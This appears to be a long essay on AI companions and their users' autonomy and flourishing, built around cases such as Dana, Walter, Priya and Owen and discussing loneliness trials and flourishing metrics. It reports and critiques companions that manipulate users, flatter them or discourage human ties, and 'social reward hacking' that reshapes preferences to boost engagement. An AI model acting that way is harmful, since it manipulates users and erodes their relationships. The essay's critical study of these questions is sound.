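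Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn to govern themselves with help. Children learn to weigh reasons because adults ask them for reasons, and adults keep trusting their own judgement partly because others take it seriously. Some philosophers hold only that good relationships cause autonomy. Others hold that certain relationships are part of what autonomy is, so someone who lives in complete subordination lacks it even if she is content. That stronger claim implies that a nun who has thought carefully about her vow of obedience may still lack autonomy, which is hard to accept.

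The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on several of these ideas. It divides autonomy into authenticity (having motives that do not come from manipulation or deception) and agency (being able and free to act on those motives). Competence, such as understanding and self-control, supports both. The report notes that researchers have not agreed on how to define autonomy in people's interactions with AI, which makes effects on it difficult to measure.

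### Three users

Dana has resolved to stop talking to her AI companion at eleven, but most nights she keeps talking and regrets it. Walter, a housebound widower, talks to his companion every day and would be distraught to lose it. He has thought about this dependence and is glad to have the companion. Priya began using a companion when she moved to a new city and badly wanted friends. A year later her colleagues invite her out, but she no longer cares to go, and she says she is content.

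| Account | Dana | Walter | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Not autonomous, since she acts on a desire she rejects | Autonomous | Autonomous, if she remains content on reflection |
| History | Not autonomous, since these accounts usually require endorsement as well | Autonomous, unless his attachment arose in a way he would have resisted | Depends on whether she would have resisted the fading of her wish |
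| Relational | Not autonomous here, though a friend might help her keep her resolution | Autonomous, if he keeps his self-trust and nobody dominates him | In doubt, since she is losing people who support and question her judgement |

The accounts agree about Dana, and critics can use her case without claiming that companionship with an AI is bad. Breaking a resolution now and then is ordinary weakness. Her autonomy is seriously reduced only if she repeatedly fails at something that matters to her. The dependency profile in the steering-vector trial does not show how many users are like Dana, because it did not include whether users wanted to stop.

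Walter's isolation limits his life, but the companion did not cause it, and removing the companion would not cure it. Other users are less settled than he is. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, said "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI" and explained that there seemed to be no one else. Such a person may endorse using the companion, given the options, and still wish for better ones. Asking whether users endorse their desire for the companion would miss this complaint.

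The accounts disagree about Priya's case, which resembles what philosophers call an adaptive preference, a desire reduced to fit what is available. Jon Elster's standard example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Such adjustment can be good, as when a runner who loses a leg comes to love chess. Donald Bruckner has argued that adaptive preferences are worth pursuing when the person endorses them on reflection.

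Unlike the fox, Priya can still have what she has stopped wanting. She lost interest because she found something easier. But if she keeps declining invitations, they will stop, and she will be content without friends even though by then they would be hard to make.

Or she may simply have discovered that she likes being alone. One test would be to tell her how the change came about, including how the companion flattered her and its maker profited. If she didn't mind, there would be little to object to on a historical account. If she were appalled, she would no longer endorse the desire, so it would not be her own on the endorsement account either. The two accounts therefore mostly lead to the same conclusion when the person reflecting is well informed. They still differ if the companion has weakened her ability to mind, because she would then endorse the result however much she knew.

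### What users come to believe about themselves

People plan their lives based partly on what they think they are like. If Tom believes he is patient, he will not work on his temper. The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people form such beliefs largely from the reactions of others. Someone whose friends laugh at his jokes concludes that he is funny.

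A companion is a poor source of this kind of feedback because it tends to agree and knows only what the user tells it. Tom's wife has seen him shout at his sister and can talk to other people who know him, while his companion has only his own account of his patience. Leuenberger adds in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026) that companions seldom respond to cruelty with anger or resistance, so a user who is cruel to one may not recognise the behaviour as cruel. She also lists the stigma of having an AI partner as a risk, since people find it harder to be at ease with a part of themselves that others despise.

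One experiment bears on these philosophical arguments. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly more favourably compared with the average person, and their intellectual humility did not change. They rated themselves slightly more favourably compared with particular people in their lives, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

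By contrast, a single flattering exchange in Cheng and colleagues' experiments made people surer that they were right about a particular quarrel. Flattery seems to change such specific judgements much faster than it changes a person's general self-image. The three-week result does not show what happens to someone who spends years in a close relationship with a companion. The chatbots in that study also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they could not develop a view of the user over time and repeat it back to them.

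### Endless, needy and fragile relationships

Knox and colleagues describe traits of AI companions that may be harmful and suggest how each could lead to harms such as reduced autonomy. They present these explanations as hypotheses for others to test.

One trait is the lack of a natural endpoint. Human relationships often fade when people move, quarrel or find new interests, whereas a companion stays available until the user leaves or the company withdraws it. Some users find it hard to leave. A Replika user quoted in the paper asked, "How do I ensure my AI is able to go on without me". Someone who continues out of duty to a character that will not suffer has lost some control over their time. But a public library has no natural endpoint either, and people don't generally feel trapped by it, so the lack of an ending seems to threaten autonomy mainly when a user also feels responsible for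 the companion.

Needy companions encourage that feeling. Knox and colleagues call the trait "high attachment anxiety" and cite a Replika character who repeatedly told a user that he preferred her not to date anyone else. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that often expressed their own needs and made their love conditional on the user's investment. Some claimed that only they could understand the user, and that family or friends did not deserve to hear the user's troubles. A user who believes this may stop confiding in the people who could tell her it is false.

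Researchers have tested parts of this mechanism. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small robot objected fearfully when some participants, chosen at random, went to switch it off. Those participants left it on more often than the others, and many gave compassion as a reason. Kirk and colleagues report that, in the steering-vector trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings by about 5 points out of 100. A single session had no such effect. A month of warm conversation may therefore make a companion's plea more believable. Neither experiment tested whether people give up friends or plans to look after a needy companion.

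A company can end or change a user's relationship with an AI companion without the user's consent. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from its main interface, and some users mourned it. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) felt that the change had left their companions with less autonomy, almost as if the company had silenced them.

The distress is well documented, but whether it involves a loss of autonomy depends on the account of autonomy. Walter endorses his reliance on his companion, so on an endorsement account he has lost none. Yet a company can alter or remove the companion he relies on every day. Some political philosophers hold that being subject to such unchecked power makes a person less free even if nobody uses it. On that view, Walter would gain freedom if he could move his companion and its memories to another provider. *A Responsive Present,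 a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends such portability, along with control over memory and support for leaving.

### Changing the preferences a companion is meant to satisfy

Researchers usually describe AI alignment as getting a system to do what people want, and they often treat those wants as fixed. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails when someone has a long relationship with an AI, because the relationship changes what the person wants. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

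Suppose Priya wants six hours of human company a week and gets two. Her AI companion could encourage her to join a running club. If that raised her total to four hours, she would have two-thirds of what she wants. If her wish instead faded to two hours, she would have all of what she wants. A measure based only on how fully her current preferences are satisfied would rate the fading as the better result.

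Kirk and colleagues call one version of this problem "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise a short-term score, such as conversation length or user ratings, but harm the person's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) raises a related worry, that a companion able to predict a user's desires could prompt them before the user has formed them. Both papers are conceptual, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish legitimate changes of preference from undue influence.

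Experiments show that preferences do change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human.

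| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Participants were randomly assigned, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift, although the analysis covers fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. At the end, most participants still said they would choose a human, but the researchers did not track whom they turned to afterwards. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users at two points in time, found that sustained companionship predicted less human interaction, but people who were already withdrawing may have used companions more.

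People can change their preferences by learning, so a changed preference is not necessarily a corrupted one. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, 944 people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. People who had asked for an AI but got a human became more likely to choose a human, and participants generally found the stranger less judgemental than they had expected.

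This fits the fairly innocent explanation that people come to favour whatever they have tried and found better than they feared. It also suggests that a few good conversations with colleagues might revive some of Priya's wish for company. But her companion is available every night and her colleagues are not, so most of her experience is with the companion. Each time she chooses it, she loses a chance to find out that people are easier to talk to than she thinks.

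### How companions could support autonomy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on companions as early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with people, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The report cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about a million people by the report's figures, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate is only of attachment, though, and some of those people may be more like Walter than Dana.

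The report also notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by giving people the confidence to act on their own decisions. Leuenberger thinks companions can help users reflect on themselves, much as a diary does, and try out identities without fear of judgement. A man unsure of his sexuality could talk it through with a companion before he tells anyone he knows. If that helps him work out what he wants, it makes him more autonomous on any of the three accounts.

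People can also use companions for practice. Knox and colleagues cite research in which voice-based agents showed promise in helping autistic adolescents manage daily routines and practise conversations they could later have with people. Tom could practise ringing his sister, but this would help him only if he then rang her, which an agreeable companion may make less likely. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot were more inclined than those who had used a neutral one to feel they had already talked about it enough.

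Companions may be most valuable to people in controlling relationships. Suppose a woman's husband has cut her off from her friends and tells her that she imagines things. A companion could take her account seriously, help her see a pattern in his behaviour and find the number of a refuge. On relational accounts of autonomy, this would matter so much because he has removed the people who helped her trust her own judgement. But a sycophantic companion would be dangerous, because it might agree with her if she wrote that the quarrels were all her fault. Her husband might also read the conversations. The benefit is plausible, but like many of the harms, it is a hypothesis.

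### Whether adults may choose their company

John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something or stop them from doing it. Adults are free to marry unwisely or live as hermits, so defenders of companions can ask why talking to an AI should be different. A critic who tells Walter that his contentment is not really his own seems to respect him less than the company does.

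This objection is strong where the user understands how the companion influences people, can leave without great difficulty and still approves of the relationship on reflection. Walter's isolation is a reason to offer him more human company, which he can accept or refuse, but not to override his choice. The objection is much weaker for Dana, because helping her stop at eleven would carry out her own decision. For Priya, it rules out forcing her to see her colleagues, but it allows telling her how her preferences may have changed. The objection applies only to adults, and whether teenagers can make this choice is a separate question.

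Many users never decide to have a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support often begins by accident, as when someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. The paper compares this to how friendships form at work. The comparison partly helps defenders of AI companions, since people don't usually think an unplanned friendship makes someone less free. How the relationship started matters less than whether users later notice what it has become and can change it.

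Some people also prefer flattery after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, and those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. This is a reason not to forbid agreeable companions, but a poor reason to make every companion agreeable by default, since nearly half chose something else. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot also could not learn from a brief conversation how weeks of use might affect them.

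Anti-paternalism protects users' choices, not companies'. A rule against companions falsely claiming to suffer would leave Walter free to talk all night. It would limit what the company may do to him, and Mill's principle allows restricting one party to protect another. The objection is stronger against measures that restrict users directly, such as a ban on romantic characters or a compulsory limit of an hour a night. That limit would help Dana but deprive Walter of evenings he values. A limit that users could set for themselves, and could not cancel just before it took effect, would help Dana without restricting Walter.

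## Flourishing and the contented user

Adults may be entitled to choose their own company and still choose badly. Mill thought people often did, and that others should mostly let them. A critic can therefore agree to leave a contented user alone and still believe that the AI companion is making his life worse.

Owen is a 52-year-old translator who lives alone and works from home. Every evening he talks to an AI companion for two hours about books, his day and what to cook. He enjoys these conversations and is generally in good spirits. He knows that he is talking to a language model, that it agrees with people too readily and that a company profits from his subscription. He sees his brother at Christmas and a former colleague every couple of months. Nobody has deceived him and he has never wanted to stop, so the arguments about manipulation and autonomy hardly apply to him. If the companion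 harms him, it must do so by depriving him of something he does not miss.

The answer also depends on what Owen would have done without the companion. In one version of the case, he would have watched television alone. In another, he would have spent some of those evenings at a pub quiz, which he found rather tiring, and made two good friends there.

### Theories of a good life

According to hedonism, a person's life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain, and nothing else matters in itself. Pleasure includes enjoying a conversation as well as a meal. Hedonism tends to favour Owen's companion, but the pleasure and pain that count are those of his whole life. If he falls ill at 75, two old friends might bring him more happiness than the companion would, and that could outweigh years of slightly duller evenings.

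Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that what he wants actually happens, whatever he feels about it. If Owen wants amusing conversation, he has it. If he also wants somebody to care whether he is alive, talking to software may not satisfy that desire, however cheerful he feels. A theory based on actual desires has trouble with cases like Priya's, because it implies that a person can become better off simply by coming to want less.

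Informed-desire theories try to avoid this by counting only what a person would want if he knew the relevant facts and could vividly imagine the alternatives. Owen believes nothing false, but that doesn't make him fully informed. He never made the two friends, so he may not know what he is missing. Like many participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments, he may also expect strangers, such as the quiz team, to be more judgemental than they are. But nobody, including Owen, can say with confidence what he would want if he knew everything relevant.

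On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and usually pleasure. Perfectionism, which goes back to Aristotle, offers a reason why such things are good. Modern versions hold that people flourish by developing and exercising the capacities characteristic of human beings. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) lists capacities for thinking, for relationships and moral judgement, for creativity and for willpower. Reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter lacks most of the value of climbing it, because the flight doesn't exercise the capacities that the climb does.

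| Theory | If Owen would have watched television | If he would have made two friends |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Better off with the companion | Better off if it brings him more pleasure over his whole life |
| Actual desires | Better off | Better off, unless he also wants friends |
| Informed desires | Better off, unless he would reject it on learning more | Worse off if he would want the friends once he knew what having them was like |
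| Objective list | Better off, since he gains pleasure and loses no friends | Depends on how much friendship counts against pleasure |
| Perfectionism | Probably better off, unless the companion weakens his social capacities | Probably worse off |

The theories of flourishing mostly agree about whether an AI companion harms someone who would otherwise be watching television. For users with nothing better to do, the choice of theory therefore matters much less than what they would otherwise be doing. The theories disagree mainly about users who give up something valuable for the companion and don't mind.

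### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank but believes they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Everybody else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. If only pleasure mattered, people should want to plug in for life, but Nozick expects most to refuse. He suggests that they want to do certain things as well as feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

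Owen gets the feeling of company without another person, as he could in an experience machine. But he knows what the companion is, whereas the person in the tank has forgotten about the machine. Owen can close the app whenever he likes, and he spends the other 22 hours of the day outside it. He also really does much of what he seems to be doing. If a conversation helps him see why a sentence in his translation is clumsy, he has understood something, whereas the person in the tank only seems to be writing a novel.

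In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) points out that people can correctly judge that a chatbot does not care about them and still experience the relationship as one of mutual care. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal.

One hedonist reply to Nozick is that people refuse the machine because they prefer whatever they already have. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking people to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place in such a machine. When he told them nothing about what their real lives would be like, close to half chose to stay plugged in. This suggests that familiarity explains part of the refusal, but it does not explain why the others chose to leave without any promise that they would be happier. A preference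 for the familiar could also affect how Owen judges his evenings, which have settled into a routine.

Another reply is that people distrust the machine because pleasures based on illusion usually end badly. A man who ignores his debts, for example, feels fine until his creditors come to collect. People may carry this lesson over to Nozick's example, even though he has ruled out that outcome. But explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false. Evolution can explain why people value pleasure, but hedonists don't conclude from this that pleasure is worthless.

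We can test Owen's case more fairly without the tank. Suppose that Neil spends his evenings talking to a friend, and that he and Owen feel exactly the same pleasure throughout their lives. Anyone who thinks Neil's life goes better must believe that something besides pleasure matters. It is hard to keep other differences out of the example, because we naturally imagine the friend driving Neil to hospital when he breaks a leg, but many people will still favour Neil's life.

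Even if the critics are right, their argument counts only against hedonism. A desire theorist can say that real friendship matters to people who want it, and that Owen doesn't want it. The critics need an objective theory of well-being to show that he is still missing something.

### The perfectionist argument

*Empathetic Large Language Models, the social capacities and human flourishing* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, contains an argument of this kind that can be set out in five steps.

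1. People flourish by developing and exercising their human capacities.
2. These include social capacities, such as the capacity for friendship.
3. Certain properties of language models, and the way people now use them as companions, are likely to impoverish users' social capacities.
4. The spread of companions could also lead people to withdraw further from those who could be genuine friends.
5. So companions, as people now use them, are likely to make their users flourish less.

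The article grants that empathetic models hold some promise, and suggests features that would make them tools for practising social interaction and improving how users communicate. What users learn must eventually help them with other people. On this account, if Owen used the companion to rehearse a difficult call to his brother and then made the call, it would have helped him to flourish. The article objects to a companion that replaces the call.

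Ferdman's work helps explain how step 3 could be true. Ferdman compares capacities to skills, which people acquire slowly by trying, failing and adjusting. They usually learn from others, who show them how to do something and why it is worth doing well. Physical presence helps too, because people learn to pay attention to each other partly through voice and gaze. Ferdman calls an environment with few occasions for such practice "capacity-hostile". At the quiz, Owen would have to sit through a teammate's long story, notice when he was boring someone and apologise for a joke that went wrong. His companion never gets bored, and he can end any conversation with it that he finds dull.

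Ferdman adds that people who develop a capacity only shallowly may never learn to value its more demanding forms. This could be why Owen doesn't miss having close friends, and if so, his contentment is poor evidence that he lacks nothing. But the same explanation could fit anyone who is content without something, including a person who has never cared for opera. To apply it to Owen, critics need independent evidence that his capacity for friendship has weakened.

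They also need a comparison with what Owen would otherwise have done. If he would have watched television, which gives him no practice with people either, step 3 shows harm only if talking to a companion weakens his social capacities more than watching television would. The companion could do this by teaching him bad habits, such as expecting to be agreed with, but that is a stronger claim than that he gets too little practice.

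Perfectionists disagree about how bad an unused capacity is. The philosopher Gwen Bradford holds that each capacity has a proper result. Reasoning should produce knowledge, for example, so it is bad for a person to reason his way to a false belief, while not reasoning at all merely adds nothing good. Other perfectionists think that a stunted capacity is bad in itself. They argue that a state that keeps children ignorant seems to harm them even if they grow up happy. Owen's solitary evenings mostly leave good things out of his life on Bradford's view, but on the harsher view they could make his life positively bad.

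Step 1 is also open to dispute. Ferdman's version of perfectionism holds that a flourishing life is well rounded, which implies that a great mathematician with no friends would have had a better life with some. Some people find this obvious and others find it presumptuous. Perfectionism does allow for many kinds of good life, and Owen uses several of his capacities in his work and some of them when he argues with his companion about a novel.

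### Whether a contented user has been thwarted

Helton describes a loss that users can suffer even if their social skills do not decline. On this view, the capacity for friendship, like the capacity for knowledge, is central to what makes human beings valuable, and obstructing its use is bad in itself. Some people bond with a chatbot in a way that amounts to an attempt at mutual care. Helton holds that a language model can neither care nor receive care for its own sake, so the attempt is bound to fail. Helton compares these users to someone who seeks knowledge through pseudo-science, whose methods cannot give her knowledge even if she enjoys using them.

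On this view, the user loses something even if he believes nothing false and can still make friends elsewhere. Helton accepts that the benefits may outweigh the loss, especially for someone isolated, and exempts people who use a chatbot to practise or to relieve boredom.

A reader objected in the comments that a man who chooses to tie his own legs together cannot walk, but nothing bad has happened to him. Similarly, if Owen knows that the companion cannot offer friendship and wants only pleasant conversation, he has not tried to make a friend and failed. Helton could answer that how Owen relates to the companion shows what he is attempting, whatever he believes about it. That seems right for a user who lies awake hoping that the companion is not lonely. But feeling something like mutual care is different from trying to obtain it. People cry over a dying character in a film without having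 tried and failed to comfort her. Helton's argument applies to some contented users, and whether Owen is one of them depends on what he is looking for when he opens the app.

### Measuring flourishing in six domains

Researchers need a measure of flourishing to compare the lives of real users. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) define flourishing as the extent to which a person has reached a state where every aspect of their life is good, including their communities and surroundings. Nobody reaches that state completely, so lacking something does not set Owen apart.

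VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, measures flourishing with a 12-item questionnaire that has two items for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Financial security is a means to the other five, which are ends in themselves. VanderWeele and Teubner argue that people in nearly all cultures value these things, though they do not claim that the list is complete. Researchers have used the questionnaire in many countries.

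The questionnaire relies entirely on self-report, as Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing*. In the version VanderWeele published in 2017, the two items on relationships cover how content people are with their relationships and whether these are as satisfying as they would want. Owen could give himself nine out of ten on both. Such a measure cannot detect a loss that the person does not feel, which is the loss that worries perfectionists. Ruan and colleagues propose adding other indicators, including how often people see each other and how good those interactions are.

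### When happiness rises and relationships suffer

Suppose that researchers use such indicators and score each domain from 0 to 10. A simple way to combine the scores, which Ruan and colleagues use for a slightly different list of dimensions, is a weighted sum:

F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆.

Each x is the score in one domain, each w is the weight given to that domain, and the weights add up to 1. If Owen had gone to the quiz, he would have scored 5 for happiness, 7 for health, 6 for meaning, 7 for character, 6 for relationships and 8 for financial security. With the companion, his happiness is 8 and his relationships score is 3, while the other four scores stay the same. (The numbers are invented.)

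| Weights | Total without the companion | Total with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equal | 6.50 | 6.50 | 0 |
| Happiness 0.30, the others 0.14 each | 6.26 | 6.74 | +0.48 |
| Relationships 0.30, the others 0.14 each | 6.42 | 5.94 | −0.48 |

The change in the total is 3 × (weight of happiness − weight of relationships), so the companion improves Owen's life if happiness has more weight than relationships and makes it worse if happiness has less. Better data on his evenings would not settle which is true, because people can agree on all twelve scores and still disagree about the weights. Choosing the weights is in effect choosing between theories of a good life. A hedonist, for example, would put all the weight on happiness, for a gain of 3 points.

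The method of combining the scores can also change the answer. A geometric mean multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, which penalises uneven scores. On this measure, Owen's score would fall from 6.43 to 6.19, although his ordinary average stays the same. Researchers could also set a minimum for each domain, so that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a serious loss. With a minimum of 4, the companion would fail however happy it made him. These rules may be sensible, but each rests on the judgement that a balanced life is better than a lopsided one.

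### The call to discontinue social chatbots

VanderWeele and Teubner take a much firmer position on companions. They sort AI products into those that are clearly helpful or harmless, those that help up to a point, and those that are likely to be detrimental. They put social and relational chatbots, their term for companions, in the last group. They conclude that developers should discontinue "most or all" of these chatbots, and advise users to give them up. In the blog post *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele goes further and calls for developers to stop making them entirely.

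Critics argue that companions may relieve loneliness for a while but reduce the time and motivation people have for meeting face to face. In their view, companions also lead users to expect more sympathy and comfort than a real friend or partner can give. Users then become less able to form relationships, and since relationships affect happiness, meaning and character, this harms the rest of their lives.

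Each of these steps is plausible, but the evidence for the whole chain is thin. To support the claim of long-term harm, VanderWeele and Teubner cite a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues that compared different ways of using a chatbot. Every group in that trial used a chatbot, as Ruan and colleagues note in a later paper, so it cannot show that users end up worse off than they would have been without one. Ruan and colleagues, who include Teubner, also describe research on the causal effects of chatbots on flourishing as relatively scarce. VanderWeele and Teubner themselves say that studies of longer-term loneliness and of how people form relationships would be valuable. Their evidence justifies a warning and a serious programme of research, but not withdrawing companions from everybody, including people like Walter, who would lose his evening conversations without gaining any visitors.

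The paper also argues that many of AI's benefits are merely instrumental, while many of its threats are to parts of flourishing itself. That may be true of software that plans train journeys, but it doesn't fit companions well. Happiness is one of the paper's own five ends, so the pleasure Owen gets from his evenings is the same kind of benefit as the friendships he may be losing.

Defenders of AI companions are more pessimistic about the alternatives. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom Nautilus quotes, wrote that "for most people real human attention is scarce" and AI companions can be better company than many real people. If he is right, television is a realistic baseline for many users.

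VanderWeele and Teubner make a better argument about people who don't use companions. If Owen stays at home, the quiz team is one player short. If enough people do the same, the pub cancels the quiz, and the other regulars lose a place to meet. Owen's choice could then be good for him and still leave his neighbours slightly worse off. This argument does not require overruling his judgement of his own life. But the effect would be hard to measure, as the paper acknowledges, because a trial comparing individual users would miss it. The argument also counts against television and good novels, and few people think anyone has a duty to attend a pub quiz.

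### Flourishing as a measure of success for AI

*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes designing AI systems in general to support human and ecological flourishing as well as prevent harm, and evaluating them on how well they do this. Under this proposal, the support should allow for different values and follow the user's direction.

Ruan and colleagues propose a "Return on Flourishing", by analogy with return on investment:

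RoF = ΔF / C,

where ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the resources spent. If Owen's companion costs £120 a year and raises his total by 0.48, its return is 0.004 points per pound. With the weights that favour relationships, the return is −0.004. The ratio inherits every dispute about the weights, which the paper says still need calibration and democratic agreement.

The paper is meant to measure what an AI system contributes compared with what would have happened otherwise, but its formula for ΔF also has a baseline problem, because it subtracts earlier flourishing from later flourishing. People may well take up a companion at a low point, and the formula would credit the companion with their whole recovery, even though many of them would have recovered anyway.

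Ruan and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually make flourishing part of what an AI system optimises. If the scores came from self-reports, a companion could raise Owen's score by making him content with few friends, an example of what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. Ruan and colleagues say their measure is not ready to serve as a reward for AI systems, and they want to combine self-reports with other data, partly because a single target is easy to game.

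A simpler approach is to rate what models say. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) presents a benchmark that scores models' answers in seven dimensions and combines the scores with a geometric mean. The best of the 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100. The scoring criteria include whether an answer considers long-term effects and whether it encourages the user to reach out to another person. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but a model can give good answers without improving users' lives. For example, it could score well by suggesting every night that Owen ring his brother, even if Owen never rang him.

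### Whose account of flourishing

One of the benchmark's seven dimensions is faith. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) goes further and judges AI by the standards of a single religious tradition. A church may reasonably want such a test for software it recommends to its members. But Owen, if he is an atheist, could fairly object to his companion losing marks for neglecting his spiritual life. The same objection applies to secular theories such as perfectionism, which many thoughtful people also reject.

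Broad agreement on a list answers only part of this objection. Nearly everyone values both happiness and friendship, as VanderWeele and Teubner say, but people who weigh the two differently would still disagree about Owen.

Withdrawing AI companions from the market would impose one side's view of a good life on every user, so it needs a justification that people with other views could accept. Serious harm to vulnerable users could be such a justification, but the claim that a well-rounded life is best could not.

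The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach provides a less intrusive standard. People should have a real opportunity to live in certain valuable ways, but whether they do so is up to them. By this standard, Owen's quiet evenings are his own business if he could still make friends when he wanted to, which means that there is a quiz within reach and he would still know how to join in. If years with the companion have left him unable to get on with people, he has lost an option that he may want when he is older. Perfectionists and their opponents can both regard that as a loss, although perfectionists would also object if he kept the option but never used it.

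A company cannot stay neutral about what is good for Owen, because it has to train its companion towards something. If it chooses time spent or user ratings, it has already adopted a crude measure of his good. Letting him set the goals would be more respectful, though his choices would still reflect only the alternatives he knows. VanderWeele and Teubner also propose that AI products ask users after a certain time whether they would be better off doing something else. This is much milder than discontinuing companions, and Owen could still answer that he is happy where he is.

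## Measured effects on well-being and loneliness

Owen cannot observe how he would have felt and lived without his companion, but researchers can compare groups of people who use companions differently or not at all. Their studies have lasted from 15 minutes to a year and have mostly measured loneliness, the gap between the company people have and the company they want.

The studies use different questionnaires, so researchers often express results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If 100 people stood in order of loneliness, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations would move the person in the middle about four places towards the less lonely end. A fall of 0.25 would move them about ten places, and a fall of 0.5 about 19.

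### Relief within fifteen minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways. Participants rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
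| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion and the human partner each reduced loneliness by roughly 0.25 standard deviations. But the groups were small, and the published figures imply a margin of error of nearly 7 points for the difference between the two, so either could be considerably better. The companion's 3.7-point lead over YouTube is also within its margin of error of about 4.7 points. The companion clearly did better than doing nothing, but participants in the do-nothing group had to sit alone without any device. The human partner was an anonymous stranger, so the experiment does not show that a companion comforts people as well as a friend would.

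In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes every day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each chat reduced loneliness by about 6 points on average, or 0.2 standard deviations. The drop was largest on the first day and stayed about the same over the next six.

The relief does not seem to have built up over the week. Loneliness declined in both groups, and no faster among those with the companion. Companion users' average loneliness score before each chat was 36.6, while the control group's scores fell from 37.1 on the second day to 33.1 on the fifth. Users therefore seem to have started each chat about as lonely as people who had no companion. These results support the defenders' claim that a companion can improve a lonely evening, but they do not show whether people like Dana would have joined a choir if their evenings had been worse.

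De Freitas and colleagues also tested what produces the relief by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal, impersonal assistant by 2.1. A chatbot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. The researchers did not vary how often the companion agreed with people, so the experiment cannot show whether warmth without flattery would have been enough.

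### Trials lasting weeks

In a two-week study, a companion chatbot did less well than a human stranger. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, talked to a chatbot called Sam or wrote a short journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to give consistent support based on the psychology of relationships.

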